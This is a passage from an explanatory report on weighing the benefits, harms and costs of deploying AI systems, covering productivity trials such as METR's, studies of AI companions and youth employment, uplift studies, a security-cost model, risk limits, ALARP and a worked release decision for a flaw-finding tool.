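The evidence on patients' health is weaker. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The tool may still have helped, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, which leaves even a useful tool little room to improve the figure. A study would need answers from about 24,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, and more if patients of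 the same clinician tend to have similar results. Trials of this size are expensive, so a deployer will often have to settle for evidence that decisions improved, plus separate medical evidence that better decisions of that kind help patients.

### METR's trials with software developers

A benefit seems easier to measure in programming, because the outcome can be as simple as the time a task takes. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports a trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in which programmers had to write a small web server as quickly as possible. Those with the assistant finished 55.8% faster.

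In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 tasks from their own projects. The researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

The two results are compatible. The web server was a small, self-contained job that every programmer started from scratch. The METR developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, so their alternative to the AI was their own knowledge of the code. A company that used the first trial to predict savings for its senior engineers would have expected the AI to speed them up when it would have slowed them down.

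The developers did not realize that AI was slowing them down. Before the trial they expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. This is a serious problem for user surveys, which are the cheapest and most common evidence of benefit. People may enjoy working with a tool or find the work less tiring, which is a benefit in itself, but they can't be relied on to know whether it saves them time.

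METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Taken at face value, these figures suggest a modest gain but don't rule out a small loss.

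METR doubts these results because AI's popularity interfered with the experiment. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant never finished any of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept the rules.

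A small example shows how much this can distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the rest, so the total falls from 40 hours to 25, a saving of 37.5%. If the developer withholds from the trial four of the five tasks where AI helps, the remaining six would take 24 hours by hand and 21 with AI, so the measured saving is only 12.5%.

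METR therefore thinks that the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, but considers the data very weak evidence of how large. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it unclear how many hours to count towards each task. Others told METR that they now chose different kinds of work because AI was good at it. If AI halves the time for a task that nobody would otherwise have done, the time saved overstates the benefit.

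One remedy is to pay people more for shorter and stricter experiments. Another is to have each developer work either with or without AI throughout, instead of assigning AI use task by task. This stops people from choosing which tasks to submit, but it could drive away even more of the enthusiasts, and it needs more participants to detect the same effect. A company planning a new product would do better to run the comparison before release, when few people depend on the tool and it is much easier to find a group willing to work without it.

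### When the evidence is out of date

The studies so far mostly help readers avoid believing in a benefit that isn't there. It is just as possible to miss a real benefit by relying on studies of old models. The developers in METR's first trial mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so anyone who, in December 2026, cites the trial's 19% slowdown as a fact about "AI" is describing tools several generations old.

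Studies often test models that lag behind the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It compared each model with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using an index that combines results from many benchmarks. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points.

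The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave the date of their tests, and the date usually had to be estimated for the rest. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The estimated dates may exaggerate the problem, or researchers who report dates may also be more careful about which model they use. Either way, the typical study was already behind when it was published, and it falls further behind while people continue to cite it.

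Readers often can't tell which AI system a paper's conclusions apply to. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the model tested. Among papers on models that can reason at length before answering, only 21.2% disclosed in the full text whether reasoning was on. A paper might report that AI cannot diagnose a disease when the researchers had tested a cheap model with its reasoning switched off.

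Gringras and Salahshoor add that results from an older model may still hold for newer ones. A newer model might fail in the same way, so somebody has to check. How long a finding stays valid depends on which step from capability to benefit the study measured. Findings about a model's accuracy can go out of date within months. Findings about whether nurses have time to read an alert, or whether any treatment exists for the disease the model detects, can stay valid for years because a better model doesn't change them. An old trial that failed because the advice was inaccurate is therefore a reason to test again, but one that failed because nobody opened the program is still a warning.

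Running a full trial for every new model would take too long. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using existing trials to learn how changes in benchmark scores translate into changes in what people can do, and then forecasting a new model's effect from its scores. Researchers would save human trials for spot checks and surprising forecasts. An obvious weakness is that the method assumes higher scores will keep producing benefits at the same rate. As a simpler precaution, researchers can rerun part of an old study with the current model. If it does no better on the study's cases than the old model did, the old result probably still holds.

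### Signs of a weak benefit claim

Deployers rarely have a trial as good as the one in Nairobi. A claim may still be true without such a trial, but some kinds of argument should carry little weight.

- The company offers revenue or the number of users as the benefit. These figures do mean something, because people seldom go on paying for a product they find useless. But the buyer may not be the user, as with the revision timetables, and the METR developers would happily have renewed a subscription that was slowing them down. Some gains also cancel out. If every job applicant uses AI to polish a cover letter, each of them needs the tool to keep up, and none has a better chance than before.

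- There is no comparison group. A hospital might report that deaths fell by 10% in the year after it installed an AI system, but deaths might have fallen anyway because of a mild winter or extra nurses. Medicines regulators learned long ago to distrust this kind of before-and-after evidence. When a company can't assign people at random, it can still introduce the tool in some places earlier than others and compare them over the same months.

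- The claim is a ratio with no starting point, such as "five times as many successes". As with risks, the absolute change is what counts, and the added-benefit formula can't be worked out without it.

- The benefits depend on a later model. Developers may reasonably expect the next version to be better, but its benefits belong to the decision about whether to release that version. Releasing today's model can be justified by future gains only if early use helps to bring them about, for instance because hospitals need a year to learn how to work with such a system. In that case the company should be able to name what it expects people to learn, and why a small trial wouldn't teach them the same thing.

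## Counting the harms and costs, including those that safety tests miss

The third step is to list everything the deployment could make worse and estimate by how much. Safety tests cover only part of this list because they mostly check for dangerous abilities and forbidden answers. A product that passes them can still hurt people through ordinary mistakes, make its users' lives worse over several years, or create work for people who never chose to use it.

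### An inventory of harms

The pharmacy chain's medicines assistant could do at least five kinds of harm:

| Kind of harm | Example | How to estimate it | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that hurt users | The assistant misses a dangerous interaction | Pharmacists check a random sample of real answers; multiply the error rate by the number of questions | Customers |
| Misuse | Someone gets help forging a prescription | Compare what people achieve with and without the assistant; multiply by the likely number of attempts | Whoever ends up taking the drugs |
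| Harm to third parties | Bad advice to a breastfeeding mother makes her baby ill | Incident reports, insurance claims, follow-up calls to a sample of customers | People who never used the assistant |
| Slow social effects | Pharmacists get less practice and lose some of their skill | Follow users and similar non-users for months or years | Often a whole occupation or age group |
| Costs passed to others | Customers alarmed by false warnings ring their doctors | Count the extra calls and the minutes each one takes | Doctors and their other patients |

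Some harms fit more than one row. If a criminal uses an AI model to steal a hospital's records, the theft is both misuse and harm to third parties, but the assessment should count it only once. The list should also include the company's spending on computers, staff and safeguards, though this is hard to overlook because it appears in the accounts.

Complaints are the easiest evidence of harm to collect, but many harms go unreported. A customer who feels ill after taking two medicines together may never connect it with the assistant's advice. If the pharmacists' checks suggest there were ten times as many serious errors as customers reported, the chain can multiply later reports by about ten. It can't estimate unreported harm to outsiders such as the baby this way, because it has no list of them to sample from.

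### Expected harm and scale

The calculation used earlier for misuse extends to every item on the list:

expected harm = probability × severity × exposure

where probability is the chance that a single use goes wrong in a particular way, severity is the harm done when it does, and exposure is the number of uses or, for misuse, of attempts. If the assistant makes a serious error in 0.1% of its answers and customers ask 10 million questions, it makes 10,000 serious errors. A pilot with 2,000 questions would produce about two, which the chain might dismiss as bad luck.

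Not every error causes harm. Suppose customers or pharmacists notice nine in ten, leaving 1,000, and one in 50 of those puts someone in hospital. The assistant would then cause 20 admissions. If the existing telephone line would have caused 15 while answering the same questions, the assistant adds five.

Testers can easily miss serious errors that occur in only 0.1% of answers. If they find none in n independent answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,000 answers without a serious error, the rate could therefore still be 0.3%, or 30,000 errors in 10 million uses. To show that 10 million uses would probably produce fewer than 100, the testers would need about 300,000 answers without a serious error.

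Averages can mislead too, because the people who use a product most may also be the most vulnerable. For example, a product might have 900 healthy customers who each ask two questions a year and 100 frail ones who each ask 50. An error makes a healthy customer ill for one day and a frail one ill for ten. At an error rate of 0.1%, errors would cause about 52 days of illness a year. An estimate based on the average number of questions per customer and the average severity per customer would be 13 days.

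Expected harm can also be the same for a small chance of an enormous disaster as for a steady run of small accidents, which is one reason some organisations add risk limits.

### Measuring what people can do with the model

The probability of misuse is especially hard to estimate. The usual method is red teaming, in which testers try to get forbidden material out of a model. Vaccaro and colleagues object that these exercises end as soon as the material appears, without testing whether a person could have used it or found it with a search engine. They make a similar complaint about a Google evaluation in which experts judged a model's answers to 50 adversarial questions about biological, chemical and other weapons but did not try to use the answers.

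An uplift study gives the task to people instead, some with the model and some with only their ordinary tools. Its results fit directly into an estimate of risk:

added harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

where N and H are the attempts and the harm per success, as before, and p₁ and p₀ are the chances of success with and without the model. If 2,000 people a year attempt a certain fraud, the model raises their success rate from 1% to 3%, and each success costs a victim $50,000, the model adds 40 frauds and $2 million in losses.

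Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to report their ratio U, which would be 3 here. When nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a warning that the model gives people an ability they never had. That is sensible in principle, but in a small study the unaided group may all fail by chance. If none of 30 unaided people succeeds, the true success rate without the model could still be nearly 10%. Reporting both rates with their margins of error avoids this problem.

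Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use a harmless task that calls for similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues would compare tasks along several dimensions and accept a substitute only if results on it predict results on other, similar tasks. They suggest, as an example threshold, that these predictions should explain more than a quarter of the variation in new data. This is better than choosing a substitute by intuition, but a substitute could pass with almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and nobody can check whether it predicts results on the dangerous task itself.

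They also recommend that safety studies guard mainly against missing a real effect, whereas behavioural science mostly guards against false alarms. They want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, and researchers who find no effect to show that any remaining effect lies within limits set beforehand. The laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found no significant effect of AI, would need that further analysis before anyone could cite it as evidence of safety. Their example of an effect worth detecting, a fivefold increase, seems too high for common crimes. If 10,000 people attempt a fraud, doubling a 1% success rate adds 100 victims.

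Even a good uplift study leaves N unknown. Its volunteers are also probably less determined than real criminals, who may practise for months and add specialised tools, so an afternoon's experiment with beginners could understate p₁.

### AI companions and loneliness

Some social effects may develop too slowly to appear in any test before release. They are also easy to confuse with the circumstances that led people to use the product. Both problems apply to AI companions, which are chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

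The companions may have made their users lonelier, but lonely people may also be more likely to seek out a companion, so simply comparing users with non-users can mislead. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely, half of the lonely ones and a quarter of the rest use a companion, and the companions have no effect on anyone's loneliness. Of the 325 users, 150, or 46%, are lonely, compared with 22% of non-users. Now suppose the companions help, and 30 of the 150 lonely users stop being lonely. Even then, 37% of users are lonely, compared with 22% of non-users.

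Something else could also cause both the loneliness and the use of AI. The survey found that young people with no trusted adult outside the family were especially likely to have no friends, online or in person, even after the researchers allowed for age, country and relationships with parents. A teenager in that position might well be lonely and turn to a chatbot. Gallup's researchers say their findings cannot separate these explanations.

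Asking users whether the companion helps them would not be enough to establish that it does. In most countries, users gave their AI companionship a middling rating, but almost half of users in Australia rated it highly, compared with only 12% in Poland. The researchers warn that people may expect different things from a chatbot than from a friend. A high rating could come from someone who is getting real comfort or from someone who has stopped looking for comfort elsewhere.

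Following the same people over time gives better evidence. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports "a pretty clear no" on whether talking to a chatbot makes people less lonely. Its headline makes the stronger claim that a chatbot will make them lonelier.

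A study like this can show whether chatbot use or loneliness came first, but that doesn't prove that one caused the other. Someone whose marriage is failing might start talking to a chatbot in March and be lonelier in June because of the marriage. The researchers also recorded major life events, which should help them account for a divorce but perhaps not for a slow estrangement. The study is therefore stronger evidence against companies' claims that companions cure loneliness than it is evidence that companions cause it. Results for adults also may not apply to 15-year-olds.

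A company planning to release an AI companion could learn more by offering it to a random half of a group of volunteers and, a year later, comparing the two halves' loneliness and time spent with friends.

### Young workers' jobs

Researchers have far better data on employment but still disagree. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers showed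 no comparable gap.

This does not mean that AI destroyed 19% of young people's jobs, because people changing occupations can also create a gap. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others, and five move from the first group to the second. The groups now number 95 and 105, a gap of almost 10%, although nobody is out of work. In the payroll sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%. That was still poor, since employment rose in every older age group and by about 6% overall. It rose by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

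Several findings suggest that AI is a cause. An industry slump would normally affect older workers too. The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has widened since, long after interest rates peaked. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the work.

But some exposed occupations were already following different trends before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is also larger in this sample, which overrepresents large firms, than in national surveys, and it shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the education each occupation requires. It might shrink because graduate jobs are declining for some other reason. Or AI might be replacing the kind of knowledge that graduates bring, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect they are looking for. The researchers say they are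 not estimating how much of the gap AI caused.

Remote work is another possible cause. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research suggesting that working from home weakens employers' incentive to hire young people. The effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate because jobs that people can do from home are also easier to automate (Journal du Net, *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA*, 2026). The American gap persists after adjusting for remote work, so remote work is unlikely to explain all of it.

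*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall in hiring at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Fewer contracts were also ending, and firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. If fewer people leave, a firm can hire less and stay the same size, but someone looking for a first job is still worse off.

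Statistics Canada's results are more reassuring about AI. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Some of the patterns they found began before AI was widely available, and they could not tell whether more recent ones came from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, population changes or trade tensions with the United States. A later study by the agency found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. But the Bank of Canada finds that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations are having more and more trouble finding work.

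These studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, partly because they measure different things. None of them finds that AI has caused a general fall in employment. They disagree most clearly about young people. In the United States and France, young people do worse in exposed occupations than in others, while Statistics Canada sees little sign that AI is the reason for their difficulties. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) describes Swedish research that links the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy, but finds that young people are losing ground in AI-related fields while employment of older workers in those fields rises. AI has probably made it harder for some young people to get a first job, but nobody yet knows how many.

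### When a better system costs more to secure

Some costs rise because the AI improves. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that decides how widely to use AI and how much to spend on protecting it. The most valuable uses of a capable system often require giving it customer records, connections to other software and permission to act by itself. An intruder who takes over the system gets all of these too. In a 2026 survey that Choi cites, 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than the agents needed.

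The firm's profit in the model is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α / (α + d)] × λαθ − d

Here α is how widely the firm uses AI, θ is the AI's capability, μ is how well the firm is organised to benefit from it, d is spending on security, and λ is how damaging a breach would be. The first two terms are the gain in productivity, which tails off as use spreads. The third is the chance of a breach multiplied by the damage. The damage grows with θ because a more capable system gets more access.

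For any level of use, the firm can work out how much to spend on security. If λθ is greater than 1, the best amount is α(√(λθ) − 1). Putting this back into the profit formula gives the best level of use:

α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

A small increase in θ raises the first term by the same amount, but the last term takes away √(λ/θ) times that amount. When θ is smaller than λ, the subtraction is larger, so the firm should use AI less as the system improves.

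Suppose that λ and μ are both 2. The best level of use, α*, is 1.5 at a capability of 0.5. It falls to 1.17 at a capability of 1 and to 1.00 at a capability of 2, then starts to rise. Profit is half the square of α*, so it drops from about 1.13 to 0.50 as capability increases from 0.5 to 2. A firm whose system has a capability of 0.5 would therefore be right to refuse an upgrade to 2, and a new system would need a capability above 4.5 to be worth having. If λ were 0.71, the best level of use would rise with every improvement in capability.

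Choi assigns healthcare a value of 2 and retail 0.71, based on the average cost of a data breach in each industry. These numbers illustrate the model and do not measure how much AI any hospital should use. The result also depends on more capable systems getting more access, so a firm can avoid the problem by giving each system only the access its task requires. The basic model also leaves out that better AI may make defence cheaper, which could matter a great deal now that AI finds so many software flaws.

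The model is still useful for counting costs, because λ depends on the buyer and no test of the AI system will reveal it. Two hospitals could buy the same system, with the same safety results, and only one might be able to contain a breach. Patients, suppliers and other outsiders also bear part of the damage. In the healthcare example, the best level of use for the firm is 1.00, but the best level for society is zero if a breach costs outsiders one and a half times what it costs the firm and the firm still decides its own security spending.

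### Which effects to charge to one deployment

A fair assessment of a company that sells a coding assistant counts only the difference its own product makes, not the whole American employment gap, since the company did not cause all of it. Suppose its customers used to hire 3,000 junior programmers a year and now hire 2,400, while similar firms without such a tool have gone from 3,000 to 2,700. The weak economy accounts for 300 of the lost jobs and the assistant for the other 300. If half of the customers would otherwise have bought a rival's assistant with the same effect, the company's marginal contribution is 150 lost jobs.

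If every seller does this calculation, some of the 300 may be missing from every assessment. When many products contribute to an effect, the company should therefore record the combined figure next to its own share, as with marginal and total risk. Its own share helps it choose between its options, and the combined figure is more useful to a government deciding whether to pay for retraining.

A harm still counts when someone else made the final choice. Frauds committed with a voice-cloning tool count against its deployment if the seller can foresee them and they would not have happened without the tool. Employers who cut junior hiring because of a coding tool also make their own decisions, but if the tool's seller counts their savings as a benefit, it has to count what applicants lose. Much of this loss is a transfer, because the salary an employer saves is income an applicant doesn't receive.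 The months of unemployment and the training that new programmers miss are further losses, and they may last much longer than the savings.

### Recording a harm without a number

When a company adds up its estimates, a blank cell has the same effect as a zero. The harms most likely to be blank are the slow ones and those that fall on outsiders, so leaving them out makes almost any product look better than it is. The remedy is to give each of these harms a full entry, with a range in place of a single figure. For a companion app with two million young users, an entry might look like this (the numbers are invented):

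| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Possible harm | Users see their friends less and become lonelier |
| Who bears it | Mainly users who were already isolated |
| Evidence | Users are lonelier than non-users, but the cause is unknown |
| Plausible range | Between 20,000 fewer lonely users and 40,000 more |
| What would narrow the range | A year-long trial with random assignment |
| Person responsible and review date | Head of research; before the app opens to under-18s |

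The range might come from asking several experts separately and recording how far apart their estimates are. Publishing a wide range is uncomfortable, but it is more honest than publishing a precise guess and much more honest than leaving the entry blank.

The company can then work out how bad the harm would have to be to change the decision. Suppose everything it could quantify adds up to a net benefit of $20 million a year. At the top of the range, the app makes 40,000 more people lonely, so the benefit disappears if a year of loneliness is worse for each of them than losing $500. Many people would say it is. The company still doesn't know the size of the harm, but it now knows that the harm could be large enough to change the decision and that the trial is worth paying for.

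An opponent of the product could also abuse this method by filling the list with frightening possibilities that nobody can disprove. Each entry should explain how the product would cause the harm and name an observation that would count against it. For example, an entry should say "Users will spend less time with their friends" rather than "The app will damage society", because a trial could find that users spend just as much time with their friends.

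## Weighing benefits against harms

By the fourth step, a company has a list of options and, for each one, an estimate of the benefits, harms and costs it would add to the baseline. It could simply subtract the harms and costs from the benefits and choose the option with the most left over. But a large enough benefit could then justify any danger, including danger to people who gain nothing from the product. A rule with two steps avoids this:

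1. Discard every option that breaches a risk limit or violates someone's rights.
2. Compare the net benefits of the remaining options and choose the highest.

Suppose the company with the flaw-finding model could make it more useful by letting it probe hospital networks without the hospitals' permission. The company should rule this out before weighing benefits against harms, because the hospitals have a right to decide who enters their systems. It should do so even though the flaws the model found might well be worth more than the disruption it caused.

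Withholding the model normally passes the first step and, if it is the baseline, has a net benefit of zero. The company should therefore deploy only if some permitted option has a positive net benefit.

### Risk limits

A risk limit is a level of risk, set in advance, above which a company refuses to deploy, whatever the benefit. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung collect examples from older industries in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

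A risk limit means little unless it specifies which events it covers. The US aerospace industry once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. An AI developer that sets separate limits without checking the total can accept far more risk than it intended. If it allows a 0.2% chance of a severe event from each of five independent kinds of attack, and the estimate for each is 0.15%, all five pass, but the combined chance of a severe event is about 0.75%.

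Some regulators are especially strict about large accidents. The Dutch limit on the annual probability of a nuclear accident is one in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people, one in 10 million for 100 deaths and one in a billion for 1,000. Each tenfold rise in deaths requires a hundredfold fall in probability, so the limit allows fewer expected deaths from large accidents than from small ones.

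Koessler and colleagues argue that benefits should affect where a risk limit is set, but not whether a particular product may exceed it. Maritime regulators, for example, used company revenue to estimate aviation's benefit per death, then applied the same ratio to shipping. This method would work badly for AI because revenue leaves out many benefits, such as scientific advances. Most regulators have copied limits from elsewhere, but it isn't obvious which one an AI company should copy. Across industries and countries, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

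The main reason to set a risk limit early is that a company with a finished product will find it easy to believe that its risk is acceptable. Once the limit is set, the company is tempted to underestimate the risk instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among separate assessors. For a biological attack, one group might judge how much the model helps someone acquire the organism, another how much it helps them grow it, and so on. This makes the final figure harder to manipulate because no group estimates the whole risk.

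They also think AI risk estimates are too unreliable for a limit to settle decisions by itself. For now, they would use limits mainly to help choose capability thresholds, and as one consideration among several when deciding on release. The two-step rule is stricter, which matters most when an estimate is close to the limit. A safety margin helps in such cases. If the limit is 0.2% and the true risk could be twice the estimate, the company should require an estimate of 0.1% or less. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often leave out such a margin, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for one. The company can reconsider an option that fails if it has better safeguards or better evidence. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify approving the option, because an unreliable estimate may be too low.

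Few AI companies have published a limit that anyone could apply this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one developer 3% on defining its risk tolerance, partly because its framework rules out "severe harm" without defining it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) makes the same criticism of "meaningful uplift", a phrase that developers use for help with biological weapons. Two teams could honestly disagree about whether a test result shows meaningful uplift. They could also disagree about the probability of an attack, but not about whether a given probability exceeds a numerical limit.

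### Reducing the risk that remains

An option within the limit may still be more dangerous than it needs to be. Companies in many industries must therefore make the remaining risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The idea is central to British safety law, and *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, traces the definition to a 1949 court judgment. The owner of a coal mine had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could leave out a precaution only if these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

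In an ordinary cost-benefit assessment, a company adopts a safeguard only if it is worth more than it costs. Under ALARP, the company must adopt the safeguard unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so it sometimes has to pay more than the safeguard appears to be worth. There is no formula for "grossly", but the courts have held, in a passage that HSE quotes, that cost carries less weight as the risk increases.

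HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* combines ALARP with an upper limit on risk. In the typical version of its three-region framework, risk in the top region is unacceptable, risk in the middle must be ALARP, and risk at the bottom needs no further reduction. HSE can usually judge whether a company has done enough by comparing its measures with recognised good practice. A new technology may have no such practice, in which case the company has to weigh the risk directly against the sacrifice needed to reduce it. Critics quoted by Koessler and colleagues say that ALARP is vague, encourages harmful caution and stifles innovation. HSE has been reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles of the three-region framework.

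### Adding unlike risks

To compare net benefits, a company needs a total for each option. But the harms may include stolen money, injuries, discrimination and a loss of public trust, which have no common unit. HSE notes that a cost-benefit assessment deals with this by converting everything into money. This is straightforward for a repair bill and possible for a death, since governments already use standard values for reducing the risk of death, but it is much harder for discrimination.

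Ziosi and colleagues describe two other methods from older industries. One is a weighted sum, in which the assessor gives more important hazards more weight. The other is to accept an increase in one risk if the company has reduced other risks by at least as much. Both require someone to decide how much of one harm equals a given amount of another. It is also unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should rule out a model whose other risks are low. Under the two-step rule, it rules out that way of releasing the model, though another release option might remove the risk.

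A total of expected losses can also hide connections between harms. Suppose a huge fraud and an attack that shuts down hospitals each have a 0.1% chance of happening in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of both in the same year is one in a million. If a single stolen copy of the model would cause both, the chance is one in 1,000. The expected loss is the same in either case, but a year with both events is a thousand times more likely in the second. A company should therefore check the combined events against its risk limit before it adds up the expected losses.

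### A worked example

Suppose the company has three options for its flaw-finding tool, with the following invented figures for one year:

| | Vetted access | General access | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | $300m | $800m | 0 |
| Ordinary costs | $60m | $200m | 0 |
| Added chance of a severe event | 0.1% | 1% | 0 |
| Expected loss from a severe event | $50m | $500m | 0 |
| Net benefit | $190m | $100m | 0 |

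Ordinary costs include running the tool, minor misuse and the time that software maintainers lose to false reports. The severe event is an attack that causes $50 billion in damage, such as one that shuts down hospitals and banks in several countries. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) identifies capabilities that may need demanding safeguards by looking for threats with a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but still nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion. The $50 billion figure lies between these two thresholds.

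On these figures, vetted access is best. General access brings in much more before the severe event, $600 million against $240 million, but its expected loss is ten times as large. If p is the probability of a severe event under general access, its net benefit in millions of dollars is

600 − 50,000p

The net benefit of general access is above zero only if p is below 1.2%, and above the $190 million from vetted access only if p is below 0.82%. The estimate of 1% falls between these thresholds, so a company that left vetted access off its list of options would again choose general access, even though vetted access is worth more.

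With a limit of 0.2% on the yearly chance of a severe event, the company would rule out general access before weighing benefits against harms. This can be expensive. If p were 0.5%, general access would be worth $350 million, and choosing vetted access instead would cost the company $160 million a year. The company would accept that loss to avoid a fivefold increase in the chance of a severe event, on the basis of an estimate that could easily be wrong.

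The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If the severe event cost $500 billion, vetted access would have a net loss of $260 million and general access a net loss of $4.4 billion, so withholding the capability would be the best option. Vetted access has a positive net benefit if the event costs less than $240 billion. Below $40 billion, general access would have the highest net benefit, but the limit would still rule it out.

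If rivals already supplied most of the capability, general access might add only $250 million in benefits and 0.1% to the chance of a severe event. The marginal risk would then be below the limit, but if ordinary costs stayed at $200 million, the net benefit in millions of dollars would be 250 − 200 − 50, or zero. The company would also have to re-estimate the benefits and risks of vetted access, because the vetted users could go to a rival too.

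Finally, suppose closer monitoring of vetted users would cost $40 million a year and halve the chance of a severe event, from 0.1% to 0.05%. It would prevent $25 million in expected losses, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit assessment. Under ALARP the company would probably have to adopt it, because a cost of 1.6 times the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion. The net benefit would fall from $190 million to $175 million, a modest price if the company suspects it has underestimated the risk.

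### Invented probabilities

A real company's estimate of p would often be little better than the invented one, because there is no long record of attacks with such tools to base it on. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that a company should still put a number on its uncertainty, even if it is a guess, and update it as it learns more. They point out that NASA frequently publishes both its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt. In their view, honest figures would expose the AI companies as reckless, but the argument for numbers doesn't depend on that claim. A company that gives everyone the tool without estimating p has acted as if p were below 0.82%, without having to defend that figure.

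A rough estimate of p is often enough. If careful assessors put p between 1.5% and 4%, withholding is better than general access throughout that range, so the company doesn't need a more precise figure. An estimate of 0.3% to 3% is too wide to decide between the two, and the company needs better evidence.

When assessors disagree, the company also has to be careful about how it combines their estimates. Suppose four of them say 0.2% and one says 8%. General access is worth $500 million at the median of 0.2%, but loses $280 million at the average of 1.76%. If all five are equally credible, the average is the right figure for an expected loss, because the pessimist could have noticed something the others missed. The company should find out why that assessor disagrees before it uses either number.

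Another approach is to repeat the calculation with many different inputs. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) does this for decisions such as Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview, using a game between a defender and an attacker. It compares releasing a new model to everyone with giving it to the defender first, which leaves the attacker one generation behind. For each release, it draws random values for the uncertain quantities 150 times and records how often early access for the defender comes out best. In the Mythos case, early access stayed best across the range of costs examined, but the ideal head start doubled from 12 rounds of the game to 24 when one assumption changed. The choice of early access was therefore much more secure than the estimate of how long it should last. The result still depends on the structure of the game, which the random draws cannot test.

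A numerical estimate can still mislead people who didn't produce it. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can conceal uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. An executive who sees "net benefit: $100 million" may not realise that the figure could be −$900 million if p were 3%. The company should present the range and the break-even probability along with the best estimate.

### Losses that dominate the sum

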